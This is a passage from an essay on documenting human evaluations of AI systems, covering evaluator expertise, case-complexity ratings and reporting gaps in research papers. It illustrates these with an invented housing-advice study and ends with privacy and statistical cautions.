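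Health researchers have had two guidelines of their own since 2025. TRIPOD-LLM, for studies that use language models in health care, has 19 main items. These include the sources of the data and, where the assessment is subjective, the assessors' qualifications, their instructions and how well they agreed. CHART, for studies of chatbots that give health advice, has 12 items, including how the researchers developed their questions, how they put them to the chatbot, and what they counted as a good answer.

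Both guidelines give readers more information than the label "expert" alone. But qualifications don't show how well an evaluator's expertise matches a particular case. If a heart specialist judged advice about skin disease, a study could report the specialist's qualifications in full without mentioning the mismatch.

### Scales for complexity

None of these forms has a standard scale for the complexity of a case, but some recent medical studies have made their own. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI-written second opinions on 300 of the puzzles published in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Six physicians judged opinions on cases from a set of 110, working only on cases in their own fields. They also rated each case's complexity:

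- 0: low
- 1: moderate
- 2: high
- 3: very high

The rating reflects how many explanations compete, whether the patient's problems interact, whether information is missing or contradictory, and how much uncertainty crosses the boundaries between specialties. The physicians assessed each case from the standpoint of three specialties, so one case can have several ratings. A patient with failing kidneys and an odd rash might be a 1 for a kidney specialist and a 3 for a dermatologist. An average of 2 would be wrong for both specialists, so a record should list each rating with its specialty.

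Complexity ratings partly reflect the rater's expertise. A kidney specialist may see only one plausible explanation for a case where another doctor sees four, and so rate it as simpler. The physicians also rated complexity in the same assessment in which they scored the AI's opinions, so a muddled opinion could have made a case look more complex than it was. It would be safer to have someone rate the cases before anyone sees the AI's opinions.

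A scale is also of little use if all the cases are alike. An LLM judge rated the complexity of the other 190 cases at about 2.1 on average, with a standard deviation of about half a point, as one would expect from a series that selects unusual patients. These figures are rough because Bokov and colleagues had tuned the judge's instructions against physicians' ratings for the other nine scales but not for complexity.

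A single number cannot show where the complexity comes from. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) instead uses two yes-or-no labels, one for complexity due to the cancer or its treatment and one for complexity due to the patient's other illnesses or constraints. A "no" means only that nobody marked that kind of complexity, and according to the paper, the labels are not a clinical scale. They would still help a hospital that sees many elderly patients with several diseases find the results it needs.

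Formulas are cheaper than physicians but can measure the wrong thing. The readability score in the insurance study is meant to show how hard a passage is to read, which can have little to do with its legal complexity. Beauchemin and colleagues give the example of Quebec law, in which a bicycle is a "vehicle" but not an "automobile", so swapping one word for the other can change what a contract covers. Both words are easy to read, so a rule that removes readable passages may remove some of those most likely to mislead a system.

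Organisers should also record each case's difficulty, which they can add once the results are in. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared Doctorina, a clinical AI system, with four other AI systems and a group of physicians on 150 primary care cases. All five systems put the right diagnosis first in 70 cases, and none did in eight. In seven of those eight, every physician who attempted the case also failed. Readers would want to look at cases like these, because they may be extremely hard or the answer key may be wrong.

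### How much researchers report

*Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (Bojic, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 173 papers with human evaluations, published at five leading natural language processing conferences between 2019 and 2023. The typical paper had three evaluators and 100 items.

| What the paper reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Number of evaluators | 83% |
| Evaluators' background | 71% |
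| Random selection of items | 60% |
| Agreement between evaluators | 34% |
| A statistical test | 16% |

The 71% is generous because it includes papers that described their evaluators only by naming a crowdworking platform or stating the standards that workers had to meet. Another 3% of papers described a way of choosing items other than random selection, which apparently leaves about 37% with no explanation. One of the 3% left out discussions that were hard to understand, the reverse of what Beauchemin and colleagues did with insurance contracts. Both choices suited the researchers' purposes, but a reader who did not know about them would draw a false comparison between the results.

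The newer audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues found a higher figure for expertise, 86.5%, but it also covered dataset building, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that reporting has improved since 2023.

Domain experts have been uncommon as evaluators. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an older survey of research on automatically generated text, in which only 28% of studies used them. For the other 72%, a fuller record of the evaluators' expertise might mostly confirm that they had no special knowledge of the subject, which is useful to know when the results concern accuracy.

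### A record for an invented study

In an invented study, a housing charity wants an AI system to draft replies to tenants. Four solicitors who practise housing law choose the better of two answers to each question, one from system A and one from system B. They also rate how familiar they are with the problem: 0 if they have never handled one like it, 1 if they have handled one or two, 2 if several, and 3 if they handle them regularly.

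The first part of the record describes the evaluators.

| Solicitor | Main work | Years in practice | Eviction questions rated 2 or 3 for familiarity | Repairs questions rated 2 or 3 for familiarity | Same choice on ten repeated comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evictions | 10 or more | 38 of 40 | 9 of 40 | 9 |
| 2 | Evictions | 5 to 9 | 36 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 8 |
| 3 | Repairs | 10 or more | 7 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 9 |
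| 4 | Repairs | 5 to 9 | 10 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 8 |

The second part describes the cases.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The first 120 emails about evictions or repairs that reached the charity's helpline in March |
| Exclusions | 31 emails with too little information to answer, and 9 duplicates |
| Final set | 40 questions about evictions and 40 about repairs |
| Complexity | A fifth solicitor rated every question from 0 to 3 before seeing any answers. 26 eviction questions and 10 repairs questions scored 2 or 3 |
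| Assignment | All four solicitors judged all 80 pairs of answers, in random order and with the sources hidden |

The last part breaks down the results.

| Questions | Eviction solicitors chose A | Repairs solicitors chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Evictions | 28 of 80 (35%) | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Repairs | 52 of 80 (65%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |

Without the record, the charity could report that four domain experts, each with at least five years' practice, preferred system A in 56% of 320 blinded comparisons. That sentence is true, and most readers would conclude that A is the better choice for housing advice.

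The record supports a different conclusion for anyone who runs an eviction helpline. On eviction questions, the solicitors who handle evictions chose B almost twice as often as A. Something about A's answers on evictions seems to bother the solicitors who know the subject best. They do not dislike A in general, because they preferred it on repairs. The greater complexity of the eviction questions cannot explain the split between the solicitors, because the repairs solicitors read the same questions and preferred A. A HEDS form or a SPHERE card would record all four solicitors as experts, so neither would show this split.

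That result comes from only two eviction specialists, and another two might disagree. Adding the first two specialists' written reasons to the record would be useful. If both say that A gives tenants the wrong notice period, the charity can look up the correct one without recruiting anyone else.

The charity left out about a quarter of the emails because they were too vague to answer. A system that asks tenants for the missing details could be far better than its rival in daily use, but this study would not have detected the difference.

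### Privacy, effort and false precision

A detailed record of a small panel can identify the people on it. Park and colleagues published a table of the age, gender, subject and year of study of each of their 40 students. Most combinations match only one student, so a classmate could probably recognise several of them. The table contains no quiz scores, which limits the harm. Identification could do more harm to a panel like Gong's, in which some of the journal editors did worse than chance.

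The invented record gives years of practice in bands and identifies the solicitors by number, but in a small town their colleagues would still know who they were. The charity could drop the table of evaluators and break down the results by familiarity rating alone. The two eviction specialists made 74 of the 91 comparisons of eviction answers with a familiarity rating of 2 or 3, so this breakdown would probably show the same pattern, though more weakly, without describing anyone's career. If even that would expose people, the organisers can give the full data only to researchers who agree to keep it confidential. In any case, they should tell evaluators before the work starts what they plan to publish.

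The effort of filling in the form is a more common obstacle. The second version of HEDS, described in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022), has 29 questions about the experiment and 17 more for each quality criterion. Researchers evaluating four criteria would have to answer 97 questions (29 + 4 × 17). Early users found most of the form straightforward but time-consuming. Shimorina and Belz acknowledge that researchers have little incentive to complete it, because most of the benefit goes to whoever later tries to reproduce or build on the study. They expected many researchers to avoid it unless a conference required it or it became normal practice, and planned a version that would take half the effort.

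Belz and Thomson reply that the work becomes much quicker with each use and that the benefits far outweigh it. They designed the form, so they are not neutral, but the most informative parts of a record can take little time. If a familiarity rating takes five seconds, each solicitor in the invented study would spend less than seven minutes on all 80. The organisers already know where the cases came from and which ones they rejected, and need only write this down at the time. Repeated comparisons take longer, since ten of them add an eighth to each solicitor's work. An organiser with very little expert time might reasonably skip them.

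The online tool for HEDS 3.0 flags blank fields and invalid combinations of answers, but it cannot flag a misleading answer, such as "random" for a sample of unusually difficult passages. Belz and Thomson recommend filling in the form before the experiment, as part of a public registration of its design. This makes it harder to redefine "expert" or discard awkward cases after seeing the results. Publishing the individual ratings is another safeguard, because readers can then group the ratings themselves instead of trusting the organisers' labels.

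Recording more detail also makes it easier to read too much into small groups. In the Doctorina study, 97 cases had the lowest complexity level, 38 the middle one and 15 the highest. The system led the physicians on initial treatment scores by 21.0 points at the lowest level, 27.3 at the middle level and 20.8 at the highest. These scores don't establish that AI helps most with moderately complex patients. For all four outcomes the researchers examined, the confidence intervals for changes in the lead between levels included zero, so the lead may have been the same at every level. With only 15 cases, a success rate of 50% has a 95% interval of roughly 25 percentage points on either side.

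Larger panels have the same problem when researchers divide them finely. The lung cancer study had 167 physicians from general hospitals and 70 from specialist ones, yet when the researchers broke down the results by case, one of the groups for specialist hospitals was empty. Organisers can reduce the risk by choosing a few subgroups in advance, merging neighbouring levels of a scale, and printing the number of cases and people next to every percentage. The charity, for example, should not report separate results for each solicitor at each of the four levels of complexity. With the two topics kept apart, that would split 320 comparisons into 32 groups, some with only a handful of answers.
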